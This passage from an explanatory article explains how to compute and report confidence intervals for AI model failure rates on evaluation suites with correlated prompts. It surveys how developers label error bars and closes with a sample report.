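With model A's ρ, the 50 prompts in a category give only as much information as 15 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 30%. A suite of this size can't support a claim about the category with the fewest failures. It is better to report all ten categories with corrected limits, or to name before the test the one category that matters.

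*Hidden Measurement Error* cites evidence that developers have tested several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Anyone who chooses the best of several versions or settings this way should report how many they tried and test the chosen one again on new items.

### How developers and researchers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports in its results section that 16.0% of 445 papers introducing benchmarks for language models "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests". The papers came from the proceedings of six leading conferences, from 2018 to 2024 for machine learning and from 2020 to 2024 for language processing, and 29 experts reviewed them. Discussions of this subject often cite the figure as the share that used statistical tests, but it includes papers that gave only error bars, so the share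 with an actual test may be lower.

The figure is approximate because it relies on reviewers' judgments, and when two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement across all questions was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and doesn't measure practice in 2025 or 2026. Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of papers used random sampling for any of their items, which makes it hard to say what population an interval would refer to.

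In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) writes that developers now publish more error bars, but readers often can't tell what they show. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus one standard error. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". Epoch AI, a research institute, labels its bars as standard errors in just two views of its data. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals was from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

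The difference matters because a bar of one standard error on each side has only about 68% coverage, even when all assumptions hold. For model A, such a bar with the binomial standard error would run from 1.4% to 2.6%, although a failure rate of 5% is plausible for new templates.

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the company resampled only the attempts on each problem, the bars show how much the score would vary on the same problems, but not the variation between problems.

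This survey is informal and mostly covers capability scores. There is less evidence about safety results, but the review of nine frontier-model disclosures mentioned earlier found none that reported how strongly items depend on each other.

### What a report should state

Miller suggests printing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error beside every score. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to justify the sample size as well. For a failure rate on a suite with related items, readers need the following:

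- which failure rate the interval is for, such as the rate on these exact prompts or on new templates by the same authors
- the numbers of failures, prompts, clusters and attempts per prompt, and how many clusters contain failures
- the model version and its settings, including the temperature, system prompt and tools
- who or what labeled the responses, and for a judge, its sensitivity and specificity with the size and source of the calibration set
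- the interval method, the confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided
- the value of ρ, where it came from, and the result under a second plausible value if few clusters contain failures
- when the evaluators fixed the size of the suite, and how often they looked at the results before stopping
- any items they excluded, with the reason and the result if those items stay in
- every category, model version and earlier run they tested, with any correction for their number
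- for a comparison, how many prompts each model alone failed, and the difference in each cluster.

Publishing the outcome of every attempt with its template label would let readers recompute everything else. For model A, assuming that people labeled all the responses, a full report could read:

> Model A failed on 10 of 500 prompts (2.0%). The suite has 50 templates with ten variants each, and the model attempted each prompt once at its default settings, without tools. Two people read every response. The failures came from four templates (4, 4, 1 and 1). For new templates by the same authors, the 95% interval is 0.7% to 5.7% (Wilson, with an effective sample size of 151 and a within-template correlation of 0.26 estimated from these results). The correlation estimate depends largely on two templates. With a correlation of 0.84, the value for model B on the same suite, the interval is 0.4%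 to 9.6%. For these exact 500 prompts, the interval is 0.96% to 3.65% (Clopper-Pearson). The evaluators fixed the size of the suite in advance, ran it once and excluded no prompts. The templates are not a sample of real requests, so these figures do not estimate the failure rate in use.
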